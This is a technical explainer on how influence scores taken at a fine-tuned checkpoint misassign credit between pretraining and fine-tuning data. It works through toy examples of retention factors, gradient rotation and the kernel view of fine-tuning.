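# Dividing credit between pretraining and fine-tuning data: why influence scores from a single checkpoint mislead

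## Two stages of training, influence scores, and what a share of credit means

Researchers use training-data attribution to try to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Developers train a large language model, a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, in two stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous general corpus, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples chosen to bring out some particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Both datasets affect the finished model's answers, and one natural goal of attribution is to divide the credit between them.

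Pretraining begins with random parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. The training algorithm runs through the text and changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, summed over the text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through English C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Pretraining produces the base model, with parameters θ_p. Fine-tuning continues training from θ_p on new examples and produces the fine-tuned model, with parameters θ_f.

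The fine-tuning dataset can be tiny. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the LIMA experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 curated examples and reached near-GPT-4 performance in a controlled human study. The LIMA team hypothesized that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning determines style and format. Researchers could use attribution scores to check this for individual outputs if the scores were reliably comparable across the two datasets. The division of credit may also affect payments to rights holders. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists compensating them among the uses of attribution, along with debugging and data curation, and a publisher whose articles are in the pretraining corpus would care which stage gets the larger share.

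### The influence formula

The direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to delete it, retrain, and compare the two models. For a large model, this takes too much compute to do even once per query, let alone once per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead uses a method from robust statistics that gives an example z a tiny extra weight ε in the training loss. The trained parameters shift slightly as a result, and calculus gives the size and direction of that shift without retraining.

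Suppose that θ minimises the average loss over N training examples, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on z alone. Then

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every parameter, and H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss (the Hessian). To get from parameters to behaviour one needs an output function f, a number that captures the thing whose origin is in question. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used the log-probability of a given completion after a given prompt. The prompt and completion together form the query. The chain rule then yields the influence score:

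score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The example gradient, with the minus sign in front, is the direction in which a training step on z moves the parameters. The query gradient ∇f gives the direction that raises the log-probability of the output fastest, and its size gives the rate. Between them is the inverse curvature, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. Extra weight on z moves the parameters little in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply, and much further where that loss is nearly flat.

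Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is 1 along each. Example A has a gradient of 10 along the first parameter only, and example B has a gradient of 1 along the second only. A's score is 10/100 = 0.1 and B's is 1. Without dividing by the curvature, A would score 10 and B would score 1, which reverses their order.

Dropping the curvature is common because it saves computation. This leaves the gradient dot product, which multiplies the query gradient and the example gradient entry by entry and adds up the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which sums these dot products over several checkpoints, or copies of the parameters saved at different moments of training. Using many checkpoints takes a lot of storage and computation,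 and according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), practitioners often keep only the last. Dropping the curvature also makes the scores less accurate. Grosse and colleagues tested small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, and the dot product consistently agreed less well with their reference values than curvature-based estimates did. On the language model, the sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query.

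The full formula was impractical to compute for models of that size until EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices that are quick to invert. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

Scores need a unit before they can be added. The formula gives a rate, the change in f per unit of ε. When the loss is an average over N examples, adding one more copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the effect of a single copy is the rate divided by N. On this scale, a score of 1 means that one added copy raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, about 2.7. In the score distributions that Grosse and colleagues plotted for eight queries, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above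 0.1. N may be hundreds of millions for pretraining and a thousand for fine-tuning, so a comparison between the two datasets that doesn't divide each rate by its own N is off by the ratio of the two Ns.

The formula also assumes that the parameters are at a unique minimum of the loss, but developers stop training large networks well before one. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with an approximation that is always invertible. They interpreted the resulting score more modestly, as how the output would change if one slightly lowered the loss on z while a penalty kept the model close to its current state. They expect such scores to miss large reorganisations during training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) is more pessimistic, reporting that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. The most basic reason it gives is that a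 change in parameters need not change behaviour.

Grosse and colleagues studied only models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They say their results bear on which training sequences put a response into the model's initial repertoire, not on why a fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), names fine-tuning as the next extension.

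### Two counterfactuals

With two stages of training, "how would the output change if this example had a little more weight?" turns into two different questions.

Suppose we raise the weight of one pretraining document slightly and rerun pretraining, then fine-tune the resulting base model on the same data as before and measure the output function at the end. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) sets the problem up this way and splits the effect into the document's influence on the pretrained parameters and its influence on the fine-tuned parameters. The document can affect the final output only through whatever part of its effect survives fine-tuning.

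That part could in principle be zero. Chen and colleagues point out that if the fine-tuning objective were strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), fine-tuning would reach the same parameters from any starting point, and the final model might have no connection to the base model. Pretraining documents would then have no influence on the final model, however much they had affected the base model. But the loss surfaces of neural networks have many low points, and fine-tuning tends to settle in one near θ_p, so some share of a small change in the base model, called the retention factor, persists.

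The counterfactual for a fine-tuning example is shorter because it reruns only fine-tuning, with the base model fixed and the example's weight raised. No later training stage weakens the example's effect.

A single-checkpoint score ignores this difference. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes out what it calls the naive approach for pretraining documents, which takes the query gradient, the curvature and the document's own gradient all at θ_f. The expression is well defined as long as the fine-tuned model still predicts over the same vocabulary, as it does after instruction tuning. If fine-tuning replaces the final layer with, say, a two-way classifier, the pretraining loss no longer makes sense at θ_f. A calculation at θ_f is close to the right one for a fine-tuning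 example, provided that the curvature is that of the fine-tuning loss. For a pretraining document, it treats the document as part of a single training set that produced θ_f in one stage.

Still, using a single checkpoint puts every score on the same scale. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) holds the checkpoint, the query gradient and the curvature fixed when it compares two versions of a training example, because it treats influence scores as local to their checkpoint and not comparable across checkpoints. But fixing the checkpoint changes the question. Credit ordinarily means how much an example contributed to the model through training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes this contribution from the finished model's sensitivity to the example, and argues that someone with only the final parameters can measure that sensitivity.

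### From scores to shares

Even with a perfect score for every example, fine-tuning's share of the credit is undefined until someone decides how to combine the scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000,000 pretraining documents score 0.001 each and 1,000 fine-tuning examples score 0.5 each. Fine-tuning examples fill all of the top 1,000 places in a ranking by score, but the pretraining scores add up to 1,000 and the fine-tuning scores to 500, so pretraining has two thirds of the total. Both calculations are correct. The ranking is useful for finding the few examples worth inspecting by hand, and the total is useful for comparing the two corpora.

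A moderate bias between the stages can also change which corpus gets more credit without changing the list of top examples. If the method shrank every pretraining score to a third of its true value, the pretraining total would fall to about 333, against 500 for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would wrongly appear to matter more. The top 1,000 places would not change, because pretraining examples would belong there only if their scores were too low by a factor of 500 or more.

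Chen and colleagues note that because the scores are linear, the influence of a group of examples is the sum of their individual influences. This sum predicts the effect of a small, equal increase in the weight of every example in the group. It does not estimate what would happen if the group had been left out of training, so the totals for two groups need not be shares of a single whole.

An example can lower the probability of an output as well as raise it, so the shares of credit also depend on how negative scores are counted. If half of the million pretraining documents score +0.011 and the other half −0.009, the net total is still 1,000, and fine-tuning still has a third of the credit. If only positive scores are counted, pretraining has 5,500 and fine-tuning's share falls to about 8 percent. Grosse and colleagues counted only positive scores when they measured how concentrated influence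 was in a 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 percent of sequences covered between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. They called this a very crude measure because it counts small scores that mostly cancel each other as real influence.

Net totals can also give the fine-tuning data no credit, even when all the highest-scoring examples come from it. At an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters could lower the loss. The influence scores then sum to zero too, for any query. So if a fine-tuned model has fully converged on its fine-tuning data, the single-checkpoint scores of the fine-tuning examples cancel exactly. The pretraining scores generally do not, because θ_f is not a minimum of the pretraining loss.

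The pretraining total is also harder to measure. A thousand fine-tuning examples take little time to score, while Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments and still covered only a fraction of the corpus. They found that the highest scores follow a power law, with a tail so heavy for some queries that the fitted distribution has infinite variance. A sample from such a distribution will usually miss the rare sequences that account for much of the sum, so its average will tend to be too low. Chang and colleagues avoided sampling by scoring all 365 million passages, but their method, TrackStar, scales every gradient to unit length before comparing them. This keeps examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the rankings, but the scores no longer measure changes in log-probability, so their sum is a poor measure of how much either corpus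 contributed.

The claim that scores computed at the fine-tuned model favour fine-tuning examples means that, under some fixed way of adding up the scores, they give fine-tuning data a larger share of credit than the two retraining counterfactuals would. The closest published statement is weaker. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions that rely only on the parameters after fine-tuning miss both how pretraining data built up general language structure and how fine-tuning data adapted the model to a domain, and that the resulting estimates are incomplete and often noisy. It does not claim that these estimates favour either stage.

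The direction of the error is also not obvious from first principles. Fine-tuning changes the gradients of both pretraining and fine-tuning examples, and it shrinks the gradients of examples it has fitted well, which should lower their scores. Estimating curvature on only one corpus can distort the scores of the other. A list of top examples drawn entirely from the fine-tuning set does not settle the question, because the true scores in the invented case above produce the same list.

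## What a single checkpoint leaves out: the order of training

The influence formula follows from the fact that the gradient of the average loss is zero at its minimum. Adding weight ε to one example z moves the minimum slightly, and the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero at the new minimum. Shifting the parameters by a small amount dθ changes the gradient of the original loss by H dθ, and the extra weight contributes ε∇L(z, θ). These two terms must sum to zero, and solving for dθ gives the formula.

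The argument assumes a single loss, with the parameters at its minimum before and after the change. It doesn't depend on how the training algorithm reached the minimum or the order in which it read the data. As Wang, Song and colleagues point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, two identical copies of an example therefore get identical scores, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

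Pretraining followed by fine-tuning doesn't meet these conditions. θ_f is not a minimum of the pretraining loss, and usually not of the fine-tuning loss either, and training never minimises the two losses together.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, asked which of the formula's assumptions cause trouble in practice. They proved that the formula does not require a convex loss. If the parameters are at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) and the curvature matrix is invertible, slightly reweighting the loss produces a new stationary point nearby, and the formula gives its position. But they found no guarantee that a model retrained on the reweighted loss would reach that point, because the formula does not account for the path of training.

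The training path matters a great deal when there are two stages, because a pretraining document affects the final model only through the point where fine-tuning starts. Its effect on the final model is its effect on the base model multiplied by the retention factor, which a single-checkpoint score doesn't include.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the output function is θ itself. Each example has a target, and its loss is half the squared distance from θ to that target. Training on an example therefore pulls θ towards the example's target, more strongly the further away θ is. Every such loss has curvature 1, so it makes no difference here which dataset is used to compute the curvature.

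The pretraining documents have various targets that average 0, and pretraining runs until it reaches the minimum, so the base model is at θ_p = 0. The fine-tuning examples all have target 2. Fine-tuning starts at 0 and stops halfway to 2, at θ_f = 1.

When gradient descent takes very small steps, the remaining distance to the target is multiplied by e^(−T), where T is the learning rate times the number of steps. The distance halves when T = ln 2, about 0.69, which takes 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

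Fine-tuning shrinks a change in the starting point by the same factor, the retention factor e^(−T) = 0.5. If the base model had been at 0.1 instead of 0, fine-tuning would have ended at 1.05 instead of 1.

If a pretraining document with target 0.4 gets extra weight ε, the minimum of the pretraining loss moves from 0 to 0.4ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.4ε when ε is small. Fine-tuning halves this shift, so the document's true effect is to raise the final parameter by 0.2 per unit of weight.

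At the fine-tuned model, the gradient of the document's loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The curvature and the query gradient are both 1, so the score is −0.6. The document raised the final parameter, but the score implies that it lowered the parameter by three times as much.

Rerunning fine-tuning with extra weight ε on an example with target 2 shows that example's true effect. The pull towards 2 becomes 1 + ε times as strong, and the final parameter becomes 2 − 2e^(−(1+ε)T). The true effect is the derivative of this with respect to ε at ε = 0, which is 2Te^(−T) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The gradient of the example's loss at θ_f is 1 − 2 = −1, so its score is 1.

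Per unit of weight, the true effects are 0.2 for the document and 0.69 for the fine-tuning example. If we count only positive effects, fine-tuning should get 78 percent of the credit, but the single-checkpoint scores give it 100 percent.

The influence score has the wrong sign because the document's target, 0.4, lies between the base model's parameter value and the fine-tuned model's. Training on the document moved the parameter in the same direction as fine-tuning did. But by the end of fine-tuning the parameter has passed 0.4, so more training on the document would move it back.

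Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a base model almost never apologises for mistakes. Training on a forum page where people apologise in four replies out of ten would make it somewhat more likely to apologise, and fine-tuning could then teach it to apologise every time. After that, more training on the page would make apologies less common, so the page would get a negative score for a behaviour that it had earlier made more likely.

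The score can understate or overstate the effect of a pretraining document. For a document with target t, the true effect is 0.5t and the score is t − 1. The score is too low for any t below 2, and has the wrong sign when t is between 0 and 1. A document with target 3 has a true effect of 1.5 but a score of 2. Since both quantities rise with t, the scores still rank pretraining documents correctly among themselves. The problem arises when they are compared with the scores of fine-tuning examples.

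The error in the fine-tuning example's score also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. The score is 1/T times the example's true effect, so it is too high when T is below 1 and too low when T is above 1.

| Fine-tuning time T | Final parameter | Document: true effect | Document: score | Fine-tuning example: true effect | Fine-tuning example: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
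| 1 | 1.26 | 0.15 | −0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.02 | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With longer fine-tuning, the document's true effect fades towards zero, but its score becomes increasingly negative. The fine-tuning example's score falls to a third of its true value by T = 3, because the model has nearly fitted the example and its gradient is close to zero. Fine-tuning still gets all the positive credit in every row, but the amount may be too large or too small.

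### The retention factor in a real model

In a real model, different parts of a change survive fine-tuning to different degrees. Wang and colleagues work with a general expression for training by stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a small batch of examples. Suppose the model sees z at step s and training ends at step K. The effect of including z is then approximately

effect(z) = −η_s ∇f(θ_K)ᵀ [(I − η_(K−1) H_(K−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(s+1) H_(s+1))] ∇L(z, θ_s)

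Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, H_k is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, and I is the identity matrix. The gradient for example z is taken at θ_s, the parameters when the model trained on z. Each bracket describes how one later step alters the parameter change from z, and the query gradient converts what remains of that change into a change in the output.

For a pretraining document, some of the brackets come from later pretraining steps and the rest from fine-tuning. The product of the fine-tuning brackets is the retention factor, R. In the one-parameter example, R is the product of 69 factors of 0.99, or about 0.5.

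Fine-tuning erases most of a change in directions where its loss curves sharply, because the brackets there are well below 1, but most of the change remains where the loss is nearly flat. With T = 3, a direction with curvature 1 retains 5 percent of a change, while a direction with curvature 0.01 retains 97 percent.

Wang and colleagues describe how an early training example loses influence when the model later sees many similar ones, because the later ones could have taught it the same things. A passage about quantum computing read early in training, for example, keeps more of its influence if it remains one of only a few on the subject. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should most reduce the influence of pretraining documents that resemble the fine-tuning data, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

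Tracking every step of fine-tuning would be expensive, so Chen and colleagues used a simpler description. They treated fine-tuning as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the base model. Bao and colleagues applied the same idea to large language models. If the penalty is α/2 times the squared distance, then

R = α (H_f + αI)⁻¹

score(z) = −∇f(θ_f)ᵀ R H_p⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_p)

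where H_f is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at θ_f and H_p is that of the pretraining loss at θ_p. In the one-parameter example, α = 1 puts the final parameter at 1 and gives R = 0.5, so the document's score is 0.2, which is correct.

The formula that Bao and colleagues print leaves out the factor α in front of the inverse. This doesn't affect their ranking of pretraining documents, because α multiplies all of those documents' scores equally. But they take α to be at most 10⁻⁴, so if the formula were used to divide credit, the pretraining scores would be at least 10,000 times too large relative to those of fine-tuning examples.

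The penalty approximates what fine-tuning does, and it is plausible only if the parameters stay near the base model. Bao and colleagues checked whether they do in two pairs of models, BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version BLOOMZ-560m, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b. The distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was at most 8 percent of the size of the base weights.

But fine-tuning can move a model only a short distance and still erase most of a small change to its starting point. If the base model in the example had started at 1.9, fine-tuning with T = 3 would have moved it by less than 0.1 and still erased 95 percent of any such change.

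Bao and colleagues also compared their two-stage score with one computed entirely at the fine-tuned model. They asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions, such as where a person was born, and used each score to search a set of sentences for those that state the fact. The two-stage score found the right sentences more often when the damping (a small constant added to the curvature to keep its inverse stable) was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁴ the two scores did about equally well, and neither came close to perfect retrieval at any setting. The test ranks candidate knowledge sources only against each other, so it doesn't measure how much credit fine-tuning examples would take from them.

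### What the score at the fine-tuned model does measure

The score of −0.6 in the example correctly measures how the finished model would respond to extra weight on the document with target 0.4, which is different from the document's effect during the original training. Suppose someone takes the finished model at θ_f = 1, penalises any departure from its current predictions, and adds a little weight on that document. The parameter moves down towards 0.4, at a rate of 0.6 per unit of weight.

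Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, made this idea precise with what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θ_s be the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

The first term averages, over the training set, how far the model's output on each example has moved from its output at θ_s. The distance D_i is the Bregman divergence defined by the loss function. For the usual losses, minimizing this term is equivalent to training the model to match its predictions at θ_s. The second term adds weight ε to the example in question. Bae and colleagues write it with a minus sign because they study removal. The third term, with damping λ, keeps the parameters close to θ_s.

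At ε = 0 the minimum is at θ_s by construction, so it no longer matters that the original training stopped early. The damped influence formula gives the rate at which the minimum moves as ε grows, if the curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their internal activations, treats the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF rather than an approximation to the effect of retraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a classical way of avoiding the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

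Bae and colleagues tested how closely influence scores track the PBRF and retraining. They trained five image-recognition networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones after removing single training examples. Depending on the network, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining that started from the finished parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The rank correlation with the PBRF was lower for some networks, falling to 0.52 for one of them.

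They also broke down the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Three of these accounted for most of it: the difference between starting from random parameters and from the finished ones, the damping, and training that had not converged. The errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the curvature were much smaller. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually want. A small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, showed the same pattern, with lack of convergence contributing the most.

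Bae and colleagues regard part of this gap as an advantage. If training stopped early, a retrained model changes partly because it has trained for longer, regardless of which example was removed. They also argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require exact predictions of retraining.

Dividing credit between two stages is harder. The counterfactual for a pretraining document requires rerunning both stages, but a response measured from θ_f includes neither run. The PBRF also keeps the model's predictions fixed over a single training set, and its definition doesn't specify which set to use when there are two.

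A commenter on *Influence functions*, an online explainer of the method, raised this objection, asking why anyone interested in removing data and retraining should care about the proximal objective. The reply conceded that the method loses some information, such as the role of data that caused an abrupt change earlier in training, but argued that "retraining" from a point close to the final model is still a useful guide to generalisation.

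### Further training as a test

A more direct test is to compare the results of continuing to train the finished model with and without an example. In the one-parameter example, suppose fine-tuning resumes from θ_f = 1 for an extra time of 0.1, with the pretraining document added at weight ε. The parameter ends about 0.06ε lower than without the document, which matches the score of −0.6 multiplied by the extra time and by ε. The score predicts the result of this experiment well, although it has the wrong sign for the document's past contribution.

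In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues propose further training as the reference measure of sensitivity for people who have only the finished model. They distinguish this case from two others, in which people can rerun the training algorithm or have checkpoints saved during training.

Their procedure trains the finished model further in two separate runs, one on the full dataset and one with a single example left out, then takes the difference between the outputs. Subtracting the full-dataset result removes the effect of training for longer. Since the order of the batches also affects the result, they averaged over 100 random orderings. They showed mathematically that the gradient dot product and several versions of the influence formula approximate the result of this experiment. Unlike the usual derivation, theirs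 doesn't assume that the loss is convex or that the model has converged.

They then compared the scores from eight methods with the results of further training on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and on SST-2 (sentences labelled by sentiment). For SST-2, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, themselves. For each test input, they measured the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the results of further training, over 50 or 100 training examples.

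The gradient dot product agreed well at first on some datasets, but its agreement declined as further training continued. Methods based on the influence formula were steadier but never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, for their image and text models, the methods may not resemble further training. The scores are therefore an uncertain guide even to sensitivity, at least for models of this kind.

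Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective designed to be close to influence functions, so they prefer further training as the more generic test. Their objection is a fair reason to discount some of the high correlations that Bae and colleagues found. The SST-2 experiment left out only fine-tuning examples, so it provides no evidence about BERT's pretraining data.

Schioppa and colleagues found that the predictions also stay accurate for only a limited time as training continues. They started from a saved checkpoint, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted changes. They repeated this for 32 training examples and kept the order of the batches identical, so only the weight differed between runs.

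For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For an image model, it started lower and declined steadily. The paper attributes this to the parameters of the two runs, which moved apart exponentially as training continued. Once the parameters differ by a large amount, an approximation based on small changes no longer holds. The paper concludes that influence functions can predict what happens over a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that comparing them with retraining from scratch is a mistake.

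This limit is a problem for the two-stage formulas as well, since they also assume that a small change in pretraining leads to a small change after fine-tuning. Adding up gradient dot products from several checkpoints, as TracIn does, doesn't solve it either. Schioppa and colleagues show that such a sum leaves out how each step alters the later ones, which is the same omission as the missing retention factor. (A later section compares scores taken from other checkpoints, including SOURCE, a method that approximates the whole training path.)

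### How influence changes during training

If order matters, examples should have different effects depending on when the model sees them. Wang and colleagues measured this in a single pretraining run of a 410-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia, trained on 1 percent of a large text collection called the Pile. They estimated how much each batch affected the final model's loss on held-out text by following the batch's effect through all the later training steps.

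Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch in the middle, and then rose gradually until the end. The retention factor predicts the late rise, since fewer steps remain to erase what the model has just learned. Fine-tuning data come last, so they should have the same advantage, but this can't be confirmed from a run with no fine-tuning stage.

The early peak shows that data seen later in training does not always have more influence. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing better training batches during only part of the run. Doing so only in the early period, less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the improvement of choosing batches throughout. Choosing them in both the early and late periods, together less than half of the run, worked about as well as choosing them throughout.

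An example's influence can also change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that learns which features belong to objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and only later learns to separate mammals from birds. During the first stage, training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" because both are animals. During the later stage it hurts, because the network is learning how dogs and sparrows differ.

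The method used to measure influence at each moment avoids inverting the curvature. It samples many slightly altered copies of the model and checks whether the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together across them. An exact calculation for this simple network gave a similar pattern, as did retraining without the "dog" example and tracking the loss on the others.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed an example only during short windows of training. The removal did the most damage in the window where their method had found the example most influential. This is stronger evidence than the agreement between formulas, because it shows that the timing of an example changes what the network learns from it. They also report that in language models, the influence of structural tokens such as delimiters changes suddenly at times that match known stages of the models' development.

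The toy network learns from the same data throughout, so influence can reverse even when the dataset doesn't change. A measurement taken only at the later stage would show "dog" having a negative influence on "sparrow", even though "dog" had earlier helped the network learn that a sparrow is an animal.

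## How fine-tuning changes the direction and size of gradients

The one-parameter example showed what goes wrong when a score leaves out the retention factor. With a single parameter, a gradient can only grow, shrink or change sign, but in a network with many parameters it can also rotate. A query and a pretraining document whose gradients point in nearly the same direction at θ_p may have quite different gradients at θ_f, so their influence score changes even though the texts are the same.

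Fine-tuning also makes some gradients longer and others shorter. An influence score depends on how well two gradients line up and how long they are, so changes in direction and changes in length can have opposite effects on the division of credit.

### A two-layer example

A tiny network is enough to make gradients turn:

f(x) = u(v·x)

The input x is a pair of numbers. The first layer uses the two weights in v to combine them into one number, v·x, and the second layer multiplies that number by the weight u to give f(x). The gradient features of x are the derivatives of f with respect to u, v₁ and v₂, which are v·x, ux₁ and ux₂. All three depend on the current weights. In a one-layer model, f(x) = v·x, the gradient features would be x itself throughout training.

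The dot product of the gradient features of two inputs x and x′ is

(v·x)(v·x′) + u²(x·x′)

The first term compares the first layer's responses to the inputs, and it grows as training turns v towards those inputs. The second term compares the inputs themselves.

Suppose the query is (1, 1), the only pretraining input is (1, 0), and the only fine-tuning input is (0, 1). The query shares one coordinate with each, so in an untrained model with u = 1 and v = (0, 0) it is equally similar to both. Pretraining then moves v to (1, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (1, 2), with u held at 1 to keep the numbers round.

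| Model | v | Query features | Pretraining features | Fine-tuning features | Query · pretraining | Query · fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Base | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | (1, 2) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 7 |

At the base model, the query is twice as similar to the pretraining input as to the fine-tuning input. With the same inputs, the ranking reverses at the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning input's share of the total similarity rises from 33 to 64 percent.

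This happens because a gradient step on an input changes v by a multiple of that input. Training on (0, 1) changes only the second weight, increasing it, so the first layer responds more strongly to every input with a nonzero second coordinate, including the query. The linear layers of a language model behave similarly. Each token's contribution to the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of the activations entering the layer at that position and the gradient at the layer's output. A training step adds multiples of these products to the weights, so the layer responds more strongly to similar activations.

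Pretraining also turns v towards its own input, and this is the only reason the base model's features respond more strongly to that input. Similarity measured at either checkpoint is therefore biased.

Holding u fixed somewhat exaggerates the flip. If gradient descent trains both layers in very small steps until the output for (0, 1) reaches 2, u ends at 1.60 and v at (1, 1.25). The similarities are then 4.8 for the pretraining input and 5.4 for the fine-tuning input.

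### When gradient features stay nearly fixed

The ranking in the example flips only when the second weight passes 1, which is a large change for a model whose other weights are both 1. If fine-tuning had stopped at v = (1, 0.1), the similarities would have been 2.1 and 1.1, almost the same as at the base model. Some researchers argue that real fine-tuning is closer to this case, because it changes the weights so little that the gradient features stay close to the base model's.

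Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made this argument precise. They use the neural tangent kernel, which is the table of dot products between the gradient features of every pair of inputs, computed at the parameters where training starts. Fine-tuning shows what they call kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- **Linearization:** the change in the model's output is close to the gradient times the change in the parameters.
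- **Fixed features:** the gradient of the output is about the same after training as before.

If both hold, the base model's kernel describes all of fine-tuning. The direction problem then disappears, because similarities measured at θ_f are about the same as those at θ_p.

They also proved that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in very wide networks if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if, before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. For a word prediction task, this means that a wide enough pretrained model already gives the right word a probability close to 1, so it needs only a small adjustment to learn the task.

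By this criterion, the features should change more when fine-tuning teaches something the base model could not have predicted, such as an invented fact, than when it mostly selects among answers the base model can already give.

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel view by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random draws of the data for each. On 12 of the tasks, a regression on only the base model's gradient features did about as well as fine-tuning, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on eight of these.

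The tasks that failed were mostly those whose prompts did not turn the task into natural text. The prompt for classifying question types was just a colon. The prompt for judging whether one sentence follows from another joined the two with a word such as "Maybe", which made some examples ungrammatical. A well-chosen prompt generally made a large difference. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a newly trained classification layer, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel regression grew from about 3 points to as much as 16 on some tasks.

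The learning rate matters too. The kernel regression did well at classifying news articles by topic, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not show kernel behaviour on that task. A possible explanation is that a very small learning rate would have kept the features fixed, but the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger.

Their thresholds, which they say they set by hand, are generous. They counted linearization as satisfied if the linearized model achieved half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For fixed features, they required the average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning to be less than 2. If that means relative to the starting value, two similarities could go from 2 and 1 to 2 and 3, which reverses their ranking, and still pass the test because the average change is only 1.

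So a kernel that counts as fixed in this sense may be good enough to predict accuracy without being good enough to divide credit.

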